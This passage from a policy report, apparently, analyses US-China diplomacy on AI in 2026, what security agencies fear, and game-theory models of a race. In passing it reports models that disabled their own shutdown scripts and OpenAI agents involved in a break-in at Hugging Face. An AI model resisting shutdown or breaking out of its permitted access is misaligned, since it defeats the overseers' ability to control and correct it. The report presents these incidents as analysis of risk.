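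A few hours before he received Xi, Trump posted that super intelligence, his administration's name for advanced AI of any kind, would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added "That is China's position also" and "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. He evidently wanted to leave the rules unchanged rather than halt the technology, because two days earlier he had told the United Nations that America would encourage it. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took the post as a sign that he still opposed guardrails, and contrasted it with Xi's statement at the White House later that day that the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to develop AI for good and keep it always under human control.

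The two remarks do not conflict over the pace of development, though they sound like opposites. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Chinese readout of the talks at length. In it, Xi says that the two countries may compete but can cooperate even more, that they can jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, and that people must keep it under control. He does not ask anyone to slow down in these passages, so they do not contradict Trump if he only meant that China did not want limits on development either.

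According to the Chinese readout, Trump also told Xi that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate on it more. This is surprising, because ten days earlier he had called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. The White House had published no account by the next morning. Trump may well talk differently in private, but the only evidence for these words comes from a government that wanted him to sound cooperative. They are also at best a paraphrase, since they refer to "AI", the name he was trying to replace that week.

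The two governments' lists of results are more reliable because they match. The White House fact sheet, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), announced a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes the same dialogue, month and channel in nearly the same words, as the seventh item. However, the White House announced that both sides would call the technology super intelligence, while the Chinese list uses the term AI throughout.

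Neither government defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what would be serious enough to report and what each side would tell the other. A government could read the agreement as covering only cross-border attacks, or as also covering a model that escapes inside one of its own companies.

In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, explains why rivals might want such a channel. A government may mistake an AI failure for an attack, and AI acts so fast that officials would have little time to find out which it was. If the OpenAI agents involved in the July break-in at Hugging Face had ended up in a Chinese network, Beijing would have had to guess whether anyone had sent them. Xiao wants governments to manage risks separately from their competition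 over capabilities. That separation lets a state join an incident channel while still racing, so joining one is little evidence that the state is worried about racing.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Trump, Bessent and the Chinese government each gave a different account of what the leaders said about AI.

Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", according to Thorbecke's December column on the AI arms race. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he told NBC both leaders thought it good to have at least minimal guardrails, but had not discussed what that meant. On the same day he said he opposed strong regulation of super intelligence and would not allow it. Two months earlier he had written that AI's only guardrail should be a strong and smart president,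 so even speaking of joint guardrails was a concession. Without a definition, though, the term could mean anything from a limit on training to the incident channel the two countries already had.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese readout, reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. It does not mention guardrails. It presents the call as Xi's recommendation, not as something the two leaders agreed on, although it does record their agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The remarks it attributes to Trump are about stable relations and Taiwan, not AI.

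Bessent gave the most specific account the next day, in a CNBC interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He considered this one of the main achievements of the trip. But neither government has included the agreement in a written statement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

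Bessent also narrowed his wording as he spoke. He first described an agreement about "any military decisions", but then said it was that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. A general's approval of an operation would meet that condition, even if drones then chose their own targets. The Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons, but it called for human control, which is stronger than involvement, and both governments published it.

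Bessent may have been interpreting Xi's usual sentence about human control as a statement about military use. Or Trump and Xi may have discussed weapons, and Chinese officials may have left the exchange out because they did not consider it binding or had not cleared it with their armed forces. In either case, the United States has no Chinese text to cite if China's forces act differently.

Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. The decision followed a scandal at Nvidia and may have had more to do with that than with the summit. Still, a president trying to build trust for a joint slowdown could have waited a week. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were one of Xi's main requests in September. The new rules slow China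 down without requiring anything of American developers.

### What each result would cost a racing state

| Result | Who reported it | Cost to a state that wants to race |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch, November 2024 | Both governments | None, unless it planned to automate launch |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Both governments | Officials' time |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments | Little to set up, but honest notices could reveal weaknesses |
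| Guardrails, November 2026 | Trump | Unknown, because nobody defined them |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent | Perhaps some speed in combat, but none in building models |

None of these results limits how fast either country develops frontier AI. They are attempts to prevent accidents, misunderstandings and some kinds of misuse, which a government will want to do whether or not it sees the race as dangerous to itself.

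In the worked example, suppose an incident channel would prevent a few accidental wars and so cut e, the chance of disaster when both sides race, by two percentage points. A state that expects to win half the time values a joint race at 25 − 325e, so it gains 6.5 points, whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. A state that is sure of winning values the race at 100 − 400e, so it gains 8. In the earlier example of deadlock, the value of a joint race would rise from 80 to 88, while joint restraint would stay at 60. So a government that would refuse any slowdown still has good reason to want the channel.

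The channel also makes restraint slightly harder to achieve. In the stag hunt row, holding back was worthwhile only if a state thought its rival was more than 41% likely to do the same. If e falls from 30% to 28% and nothing else changes, a joint race is worth −66 instead of −72.5, and that threshold rises to 46%. This is not a reason against preventing accidental wars, but progress on accidents does not automatically make a slowdown more likely.

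Setting up the incident channel requires almost no sacrifice, but using it honestly could put a government at a disadvantage. A government that reported the escape of one of its companies' models would reveal to its rival what the model could do and where its controls had failed. A racing state would therefore be tempted to report late or not at all. If it reported its own failures promptly despite the disadvantage, that would be credible evidence, mainly that it feared accidents and escalation. It would not show whether the government thought it should go slower.

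Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", as Berkowitz mentions. Washington and Moscow set up that hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis nearly led to nuclear war. Even though both sides feared a war by mistake, they kept building missiles and did not sign their first agreement to limit them until 1972.

### What a stag hunt agreement would contain

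To show that the two governments held stag hunt beliefs, an agreement would have to limit frontier development itself. It might cap the size of training runs, restrict the use of AI to build better AI, or require developers to stop at a set level of ability until they had passed certain tests. The governments would also have to give a reason that applied to their own models, such as that haste by either country could lead to loss of control. Each would also promise to hold back as long as the other did.

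Two governments in a prisoner's dilemma could sign the same text as two in a stag hunt, with inspectors and penalties attached, but they would negotiate differently. A government that meant to cheat if it could would try to inspect a lot and reveal little. In a stag hunt, a government benefits when its rival is certain of its restraint, because a doubtful rival will race, so it would have reason to volunteer evidence about its own laboratories. It might also go first in a small way, for example by suspending one kind of training run for three months, letting foreign inspectors confirm it, and offering to continue if its rival did the same. A government in a prisoner's dilemma might take such a step too, in the hope of a longer bargain, but it would have less reason to.

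Neither government has publicly proposed an agreement to limit AI development. Bessent's plan for notices is the most concrete American proposal. Kratsios had earlier told the Security Council that worries about control were not a reason to pause. Xi has called for dialogue, human control and the prevention of misuse, but not for limits on anyone's models. Roytburg points out that Dario Amodei's proposals to the Security Council went further than Bessent's, because Amodei also wanted governments to verify each other's commitments. Trump's guardrails could in principle become a limit on development, but he ruled out strong regulation the same day he announced them.

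Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, does not expect much more agreement soon. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), she says both countries have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but that their open commitment to global competition makes it very difficult for them to take "aggressive action together".

Either government could still be in a stag hunt, because a government in one might begin with exactly these small steps. Xiao thinks sweeping agreements may be unrealistic while the two countries trust each other so little. She recommends exchanges between experts on testing AI, exercises simulating accidents, talks about terminology, and ways to communicate about incidents. If mistrust is the only thing preventing restraint, this is a sensible way to start. But a government with no interest in restraint could also do all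 of it, so the evidence will have to come from what the two governments attempt next. They have another chance in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What private talks reveal

Trump's posts conflict with Bessent's diplomacy, and there is a good case for giving the diplomacy more weight. Trump writes posts for voters and investors and can contradict them the next day, whereas China may accept a proposal made to He Lifeng and then expect the United States to keep its word. In the same week that Trump attacked AI oversight at the United Nations, Bessent was proposing a formal channel with the country Trump describes as America's main competitor. Roytburg sees the contrast as a first hint that the administration talks one way in public and another in private. The proposal also suggests that the officials behind it considered AI incidents a real possibility.

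The opposite view is that talks let governments look responsible without committing to anything. Exchanging views every few months reassures a worried public, gives the leaders something to announce, and may teach each side a little about the other's programme. Xi gained the most from looking responsible. As Roytburg notes, Xi's phrase about human control closely matched what speakers had told the Security Council a day earlier, and it made China look like the responsible party during a visit in which he also wanted looser chip controls.

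A government that wants its rival to hold back has a motive to exaggerate its fears in private talks as well as in public. Outsiders have also seen very little of these talks. They know about the meeting in New York only from Bessent and the Chinese commerce ministry, which each decided what to reveal.

Xi is more likely than Trump to have been posing as responsible. His reported words in the Oval Office were much like his public ones, and both flattered China, so they add little to the evidence from his speeches. Trump had spent two weeks mocking people who worried about AI, and an alert system did not support that image. He may have just wanted another result to announce, but Bessent's proposal is fairly good evidence that senior American officials think a serious AI incident involving China is possible.

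The agreements are not evidence that the two governments blame the race for that danger. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that the understanding on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he called for American laboratories to keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

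## Security services and armed forces compared with political leaders

Spy chiefs and generals have narrower jobs than presidents and foreign ministries, but they help leaders decide whether to race and are the ones who report on the rival's actions. A president and a defence department can also hold different beliefs about AI, so that one government seems to be acting on two different views of the race.

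### Chen Yixin's six dangers

Chen Yixin heads China's Ministry of State Security, which runs both foreign intelligence and the secret police. Chen published a long article on AI in *China Cyberspace*, the magazine of China's internet regulator, on 13 September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports that Bloomberg considered the article one of the clearest accounts yet of how China assesses the dangers of AI. Chen did not mention the American appeals, and Bloomberg found no sign that he had timed the article to answer them.

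In the Chinese text, which Caixin (2026) printed, Chen opens by calling AI the "main battlefield" (主战场) of global technological competition and a "new racetrack" (新赛道) for the strategic contest between great powers. "Racetrack" is a common business metaphor for a promising field, so it does not prove that Chen sees a race to a finish line. Cowhig (2026) translates "new racetrack" into English as "a new arena".

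Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, counts six dangers in the article, and China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) describes them in more detail. The table's last column is an inference from those descriptions, since neither account mentions Chen discussing a slowdown.

| Danger | Where Chen thinks it comes from | Would slower Chinese AI reduce it? |
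|---|---|---|
| Political rumours and "cognitive warfare" | Hostile forces using generative AI and automated accounts | Hardly, because they can use foreign models |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure | Countries and organisations with powerful hacking tools | No |
| Espionage and data leaks | Foreign intelligence agencies, and Chinese people who use foreign AI products | No, and more people might turn to foreign products |
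| Technology controls | Foreign governments that restrict exports, and closed-source developers | No, China would depend on foreigners more |
| Trouble in governing society | AI that develops faster than laws and ethical standards | Yes |
| Changes in warfare | Algorithms that make strikes more accurate | Only if rivals slowed down too |

Most of these dangers come from hostile users or foreign restrictions. Chen put first the threat to "political security, institutional security, and ideological security", which means the Communist Party's hold on power. He named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but did not accuse anyone of using them against China. He did not mention China's own hacking operations, which Beijing routinely denies.

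AI escaping human control is not one of the six, as Martin and China Daily describe them. Chen may touch on it under another heading, such as warfare, but he did not give it its own heading, unlike rumours and data leaks.

He comes closest to blaming haste when he discusses regulation. He writes that AI is developing faster than the law, ethical standards and the institutions meant to govern it. This can hurt China without any action by an enemy, and Chinese developers contribute to it. But his remedy is to legislate faster. He also wants stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor risks and give early warning, and more research into chips and basic software. The reviews might delay some Chinese products, but the research would help China catch up.

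Chen had been worried about most of this for some time, and he seems to have found better examples in the new models of threats his ministry already watched for. Liu's *From AI to to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure* describes an earlier article for the same magazine in which he warned of cyberattacks, data leaks, disinformation and AI-driven cognitive warfare, and called online rumours the most prevalent hazard. In April 2026 he described military AI in *Qiushi* as a key front in the rivalry between great powers, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026).

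### Chen compared with Xi

Two months earlier, in Shanghai, Xi Jinping had spoken of measures to prevent loss of control and of keeping AI always under human control. Chen's list suggests that the minister worries more about foreigners using AI than about AI itself.

Xi names a danger that could come from China's own models and Chen concentrates on dangers from abroad, but neither proposes slower development. In a commentary on the Shanghai speech, Xinhua (2026) said that making AI safe, reliable and controllable was not meant to restrict its development. Chen's summary of Xi's instructions, in Cowhig's translation, describes innovation as "the primary driving force" and security as "the baseline requirement".

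Chen also followed Xi in his choice of subjects. He told officials to carry out the "holistic" approach to national security, a doctrine Xi introduced in 2014 that treats political security as the foundation of all the rest. A minister applying that doctrine will deal with rumours, data and foreign technology long before he considers a model that resists shutdown. Bloomberg also saw Chen as echoing Xi when he complained that countries with an advantage in AI invoke national security to restrict technology.

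Technical officials offer a better contrast with Chen, the spy chief. On 14 September, the day after his article appeared, the regulator that publishes *China Cyberspace* released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which Martin describes as identifying loss of control as a core risk. The framework reports that models had already disabled their own shutdown scripts, whereas Chen's article said that foreigners were using AI to stir up discontent.

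### Loss of control in Chinese military language

China's armed forces have talked publicly about losing control of AI. On 11 March 2026 a reporter asked Jiang Bin, a Defence Ministry spokesman, about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of an American company's AI, and about the American use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. In his answer, which the ministry published in Chinese and English (China's Defence Ministry, 2026), Jiang warned that unrestricted military use of AI, and letting algorithms decide who lives or dies, could lead to "technological runaway" (技术失控), and that the disaster shown in the American film *The Terminator* could come true.

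Jiang's language was stronger than anything in the accounts of Chen's article. He also blamed the danger on a lack of restraint, which is relevant to whether haste makes the harm worse. But he meant American restraint, and he was answering a question that invited him to criticise the United States, so it was easy for him to agree that the Pentagon was reckless. He did not describe any limit that China's forces had accepted.

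In both the Chinese and English texts, Jiang says that people must remain in charge of military AI (由人主导), but only the English adds that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". A translator may have added standard diplomatic wording, but foreigners still read a firmer promise than Chinese officers did. Similarly, after the Shenzhen summit, Scott Bessent described an understanding on human involvement in military decisions that no Chinese statement recorded.

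Chinese military specialists sound less dramatic when they write for each other. In 2024 Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, published a review of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI in warfare. Many of the writers thought China lacked the data, sensors, networks and testing that military AI needs. They also doubted that commanders could trust systems whose reasoning nobody can explain, and some worried that such systems could escalate a crisis.

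These writers had little to gain from telling their own colleagues that China was unready, except perhaps research money, so their doubts are more credible than Jiang's. But they mostly fear unreliability. An air-defence program that mistakes an airliner for a bomber is dangerous, but it is not trying to get around its operators. An army can respond by testing the weapon longer, keeping a person in charge of it, or using it only at sea, while the country's companies train frontier models as fast as they can. Fear of escalation is more relevant to a race, because both sides would suffer in an accidental war, but the natural remedies for escalation are still rules of engagement and hotlines.

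### "Speed wins"

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, sent his commanders a six-page AI strategy. In it the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, orders them to make the armed forces "AI-first" and states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". No White House document weighs the danger of going too slowly against another danger as openly.

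If Hegseth meant "alignment" in its technical sense, he was conceding that AI may not do what its operators want and telling the armed forces to hurry anyway. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* interprets his sentence as referring to imperfect alignment in AI systems.

But Hegseth did not define "alignment", and elsewhere in the strategy he uses the word in its everyday sense. His orders are "aligned with" the president's action plan, and he wants existing policy to align with his own directives. The sentence could therefore be telling offices not to wait until everybody agrees. It comes between an order to treat learning speed as a weapon and an order to measure how fast projects deploy, so both meanings fit. Annett uses the word in yet another way, for conformity with multinational norms, in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the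 Strategic Reordering of Military*, an essay for the Pentagon's National Defense University. The technical meaning is more likely, because by 2026 it was the usual sense of "alignment" in discussions of AI and because officials more often say that poor coordination causes delay than that it creates risk. But this reading is too uncertain to be strong evidence on its own.

Even on the technical reading, Hegseth made the same comparison as Vance did in his interview with Douthat. He assumed that adversaries were racing and judged it better to join them than to hold back alone. Racing is the better choice in that case in all three games, so his sentence rules out only the view in the bottom row of the worked example, where a race between both sides is so dangerous that losing is preferable.

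Hegseth was clearer about what he expected of China. He told his commanders that they "must internalize" that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future. He did not ask what the United States would do if China held back, a question that someone with this belief has no practical reason to ask.

### Adopting AI quickly and building it quickly

The strategy describes a race to use AI. American companies build the frontier models, and the Pentagon buys them. Hegseth wanted the armed forces to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. He set up seven "pace-setting projects", including one to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. He also created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law.

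The orders work against a slowdown in training new models, though probably only weakly. A company that wants military contracts has to be able to deliver its newest model quickly, and Hegseth promised to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors were putting into American AI. In principle, a department could give such orders and still favour a slowdown, since its forces would be quick to adopt whatever models existed.

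The risk Hegseth accepted falls on the armed forces, because American soldiers may die if a model fails in combat. The Pentagon has long had rules to prevent that. Its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, calls for rigorous testing and for commanders to be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Hegseth's strategy, however, lists testing and certification among the areas in which officials should remove "blockers". Its section on "Responsible AI" bans models with ideological "tuning" and demands that suppliers permit any lawful use, but does not address malfunctions. Defense One summed up the strategy in its headline, *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026).

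His subordinates took the instruction seriously. The Decoder reports that the US Navy repeated the trade-off in its own AI strategy, and that the number of daily users of the Pentagon's generative AI platform grew from 80,000 at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. Most users presumably did office work, but the platform is also used for military planning and combat operations.

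An order like this is better evidence of belief than a speech, but Hegseth may still have overstated the case for speed. He was trying to move a huge bureaucracy that he considered too cautious, and exaggerating may have been a way to get the pace he really wanted. The Pentagon was also emphasizing speed before he arrived. Defense One counts this as the third such strategy in four years, and one that the Pentagon published under Biden in 2023 was subtitled "Accelerating Decision Advantage".

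### The Pentagon compared with the White House

Secretary of War Hegseth admitted more in his sentence than President Trump did in September, when Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a hoax. On the technical reading, Hegseth thought imperfect alignment was a risk the country should accept, while Trump's posts imply that there was hardly any risk to accept. They reached the same policy because neither wanted to go slower.

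The White House was more careful in its June memorandum, where it asked for AI to be controllable as well as delivered without delay. The memorandum outranks Hegseth's text and names control as a condition for using a system. An officer choosing between delaying a system for tests and delivering it promptly could still find support for either in Washington. On paper, the White House asked for slightly more caution than the Pentagon, but the president himself expressed much less concern.

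American intelligence agencies have mostly described AI as a weapon that people use. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier models could reshape attack and defence in cyberspace within months. Martin adds that reports of software flaws have since reached record levels, but that nobody has yet seen a matching rise in attacks. The warning has much in common with Chen's, though each side's agencies count the other among the likely attackers.

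US intelligence agencies' public threat assessments changed with the president. In February 2024, under Biden, the agencies said that AI and biotechnology were spreading faster than companies and governments could act to prevent dangerous outcomes, a concern that applies to American technology too. In March 2025, under Trump, they judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. Both statements can be true, and analysts may have had new evidence about China. But the agencies write these assessments for Congress and are supervised by the president's appointees, who can influence which true statements the assessments emphasize.

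Open disagreement within the armed forces tends to be about particular uses of AI. Jack Shanahan, the air force general who first led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in 2019 that nobody was a stronger supporter of military AI than he was, but that he would pause at nuclear command and control. Annett's objection is milder. She expects faster decision-making to give a decisive advantage, but observes that the emphasis on speed draws attention away from international norms. Neither was asking companies to train frontier models more slowly, and a general can oppose AI in nuclear command and control while wanting the best models for everything else.

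### MI5 on AI that nobody sent

The clearest statement by a security chief about loss of control of AI comes from Britain. McCallum (2025), the head of MI5, spent most of his annual speech, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, on the domestic security service's usual work against terrorism, Russian sabotage, Iranian murder plots and Chinese espionage. Near the end he turned to loss of control, which he called "one last risk I can't ignore".

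He first described how people MI5 already watches use AI. Terrorists try to use it for propaganda, weapons research and choosing targets, and hostile states use it to manipulate elections and sharpen their cyberattacks. He then said that MI5 also had to think ahead about autonomous AI that might escape human control with nobody directing it. That danger could come from a British or an American model, so being ahead of China would not protect against it.

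McCallum hedged the remark heavily, mentioning the risk of hype, saying he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios, and describing himself as on the whole a technology optimist. Insurance Journal (2025) nevertheless carried a report that mentioned the *Terminator* films alongside his words. He said AI might never "mean" any harm, but it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause some. He cited no incident, gave no probability and asked for no new powers. He wanted MI5, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the AI Security Institute to think about the problem now, because AI capabilities were continuing "to power ahead". He treated this progress as a reason to prepare, but did not argue that anyone should slow it down.

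He had some incentive to raise the subject, since an agency that identifies a new threat can ask for money to deal with it. But he also risked ridicule, as his caution about Hollywood suggests, and it would have been much easier to justify funding to catch Russian arsonists. In the same speech, he reported a 35% rise in the number of people MI5 was investigating over threats from foreign states. The passage is good evidence that he took the possibility seriously, but weak evidence of how likely he thought it was.

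British ministers had been moving away from this language. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who hosted the Bletchley summit, warned in October 2023 that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. By February 2025 a new government had renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the change would help protect citizens from people who would use AI against the country. Eight months after this shift towards hostile uses of AI, the head of the security service was talking about dangers that did not require a hostile user.

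Political leaders then went further than the security services again. In July 2026 Yvette Cooper was still mainly concerned about AI in the wrong hands, but by the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was demanding more on human control than McCallum had in his speech. Burnham's advice came from the AI Security Institute, which McCallum had named as a partner. The two men probably sound alike because some of the same people advise both.

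### What explains the differences

A simple explanation is that each agency fears what it is responsible for stopping. This explanation fits China well. Chen, whose ministry hunts spies and protects the Party, wrote about spies and threats to the Party. The standards committee, which tests and classifies technology, wrote about models that deceive their testers. The Pentagon exists to defeat foreign armies, and Hegseth treated being slower than a foreign army as the worst outcome.

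Britain fits this pattern less well. MI5's job is to stop people, and nothing in its history required McCallum to mention a danger that doesn't involve them. He broadened the job by asking what "Defending the Realm" might come to mean. An agency's task therefore strongly influences what it notices, but its chief can redefine that task if someone gives him a reason.

Public statements give little support to the more flattering explanation many people assume, which is that security chiefs know something about AI they cannot publish. If secret evidence of runaway AI were behind the chiefs' statements, agencies with good sources ought to be more worried about it than their leaders are, and agencies in different countries ought to agree. Chen and the Five Eyes agree about hacking, where they have the most secret knowledge, but Chen's six headings and McCallum's speech have little in common on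 loss of control. Xi and Trump can also see whatever secrets their services choose to show them, so secrecy can explain a difference between a leader and an agency only if the agency keeps something back or the leader disregards it.

Much of the evidence about loss of control comes from developers' own tests, outside evaluators and public incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, rather than from secret intelligence. A service that wants to know whether a model will resist being shut down can therefore learn more from a testing laboratory than from an informant in Beijing. Britain's services work alongside such a laboratory, which may be why McCallum raised the subject. The National Security Agency's classified test for new models, by contrast, measures only their hacking ability, so the agency will become an expert on misuse but may not learn much about loss of control.

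The speakers' audiences explain some of the remaining differences, particularly in Xi's case. In Shanghai he was speaking to foreign governments that like to hear about human control. In his April 2025 address to the Politburo, he spoke at length about superiority and chips, turned to the risks near the end, and sounded much more like Chen. Jiang was talking to the press about the United States, and Trump was writing for voters and investors in the weeks before an election.

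But audience cannot be the main reason Chen and the standards committee differ. They published within a day of each other, under the same regulator, and partly for the same officials. If those officials had been unwilling to hear about AI escaping control, the committee would have had to leave it out too. Audience does not explain McCallum's remarks either, since his listeners had come to hear about terrorists and spies.

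The evidence suggests that an agency's position depends mainly on its task and partly on who its technical advisers are. A handful of texts from three countries cannot settle the question, and the public sees only what these agencies decide to publish. Hegseth's strategy, for example, has a classified annex.

### Fear of AI and fear of rivals who have it

One way to separate the two fears is to imagine that the rival and every other hostile actor disappeared. Most of Chen's list would disappear too, and only the trouble with laws and governance would clearly remain. Hegseth would have no reason for haste, and the risk of imperfect alignment would simply be a reason to test more. McCallum's last risk would be as large as before.

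By this measure, Chen and Hegseth fear rivals with AI much more than AI itself. They are at least as worried about AI as ordinary officials, and Chen's article is full of alarm. But the dangers he describes are reasons for China to build its own chips, keep its data away from American products and find its software flaws before others do. Counting security chiefs' warnings as support for a slowdown would therefore misclassify several arguments for going faster.

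The armed forces fear that their own AI systems will not work, a concern political leaders seldom mention. The Chinese writers Bresnick cites express this fear, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons reflects it. It makes soldiers cautious about fielding a particular system, but it could also strengthen the case for racing, because an officer who distrusts today's model may want a better one as soon as possible.

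### How a security service can decide the game

The stag hunt is the only one of the three games in which intelligence about the rival's plans changes a government's choice. In that game, the government has to estimate how likely the rival is to hold back, and the security services supply that estimate.

The stag hunt row of the worked example shows how much influence this gives them. Suppose a president thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival will hold back. Holding back is worth −20 on average and racing −26.25, so the president holds back. If an intelligence chief then convinces the president that the chance is only 30%, the value of holding back falls to −52 and that of racing to −44.75, so the president races. The chief can change the decision without saying anything about whether AI is dangerous, and the two may agree completely about that.

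An agency can also change the decision by describing defeat as worse, because that raises the confidence a president needs before holding back. If losing is valued at −150, the president needs 64%, so a 50% chance is no longer enough. Security services are inclined to give both kinds of advice because their officers are blamed for missing a rival's secret programme but rarely suffer for reporting one that doesn't exist. In the late 1950s American intelligence greatly overestimated the number of Soviet long-range missiles, and some of the highest figures came from the air force, which stood to receive the missiles built in response.

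The same services could make restraint easier. When Washington and Moscow signed their first limits on nuclear missiles in 1972, each relied on its own spy satellites to check that the other complied. An agency that could reliably detect a large training run in a foreign data centre might raise a president's confidence from 30% to 50%. But Chen asked for monitoring and early warning of risks to China, and Trump's June memorandum told American intelligence to study foreign AI rules as possible threats. Neither assigned anyone to find out whether the rival could be trusted to slow down.

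A security body's conduct also changes what the rival government believes. Chinese officials who want to know whether America would hold back can compare a cautious phrase in a presidential memorandum with an order to three million military and civilian staff to treat AI as a race. Jiang was responding to the Pentagon's demands when he accused the United States of seeking absolute military dominance. American officials can likewise compare Xi's statements about human control with the leaked documents Martin mentions, which appear to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure.

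Two leaders could therefore both prefer restraint and still race, because each judges the other by the other country's armed forces and spies. If Trump and Xi agreed at their December meeting in Miami to slow down, Hegseth's commanders would still be under orders to report every month on how fast they were moving on AI, unless someone changed those orders.

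## Surveys of lawmakers and exercises with officials

Speeches, strategies and agreements are only indirect evidence of what governments want, because leaders choose their words for an audience. Researchers can also ask decision makers directly, or put officials in an invented crisis and see what they recommend. The best precedent is from the nuclear arms race, when a psychologist surveyed American senators about payoffs that theorists had assumed.

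### US senators and the perceptual dilemma

During the Cold War, theorists often modelled the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each superpower did better by arming, whatever the other did. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, tested that assumption with survey data from the US Senate and from people who stood in for the Soviet political elite. Respondents rated the outcomes of arming and disarming for their own side and for the rival. Plous also reviewed American and Soviet political declarations.

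He concluded that the superpowers were in a "perceptual dilemma", in which each side's first choice was for both to disarm, but each thought the other's first choice was to be the only one armed.

The stag hunt row of the worked example shows how this mistake produces a race. Each government gets 60 if both hold back and only 20 if it races alone, so neither would race if it expected the other to hold back. But if each believes the other will race in any case, both race, because a joint race gives each of them −72.5, while holding back alone gives −100.

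Partial doubt can have the same effect. Suppose each government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival shares its preferences, and an 80% chance that such a rival would dare to hold back. Each then sees a 40% chance that its rival will hold back, just short of the 41% it needs to do the same, so both race. If they do share preferences, they will not easily find out by watching each other race.

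One way out of the dilemma is for one side to cooperate first. Plous (1987), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, a laboratory experiment with the same main title as the survey, compared matching the other player's moves from the start with cooperating unconditionally at first and then matching. Cooperating first drew more cooperation in a perceptual dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma. This makes sense because an unexpected concession corrects a mistaken belief about the rival in a perceptual dilemma, but offers a chance to exploit the rival in a prisoner's dilemma. A government that suspended some of its training runs for three months would be trying the same strategy with much more at stake than a laboratory player has.

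When researchers later questioned Australians, including federal parliamentarians and members of army and peace groups, the respondents more often placed the United States and the Soviet Union in a prisoner's dilemma than in the perceptual dilemma Plous had described. Many thought both countries were aggressive. Their answers fit two explanations. The Australians may have made the same mistake about both superpowers that each superpower made about the other, or they may have judged more accurately because they had no side to defend.

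### Would a senator admit to wanting an advantage?

Politicians may give survey answers that make them look good. A senator who wanted America to be the only nuclear power had good reason not to say so on a questionnaire. The senator also had good reason to say that the Soviet Union wanted a nuclear monopoly, since a threatening rival justifies the American arsenal. Self-serving answers would therefore produce the pattern that Plous called a perceptual dilemma, in which each side wants peace but believes the other wants to dominate it.

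Checking the answers against declarations does little to remove the problem, because leaders write declarations with the same motives. Anonymity helps somewhat. Survey researchers can also use a list experiment, in which half the respondents see four harmless statements and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, and the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who hold the sensitive view. But the method needs far more people than a legislature has. If all 100 senators took part and their counts typically varied by about one, the estimate would have a margin of error of roughly 39 percentage points.

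Senators' preferences matter even though presidents and companies set the pace of AI development. The US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 of the 100 can block one. If a president negotiated a treaty on mutual restraint with China, a minority of senators who preferred to race could block it.

### National security practitioners on losing control of AI

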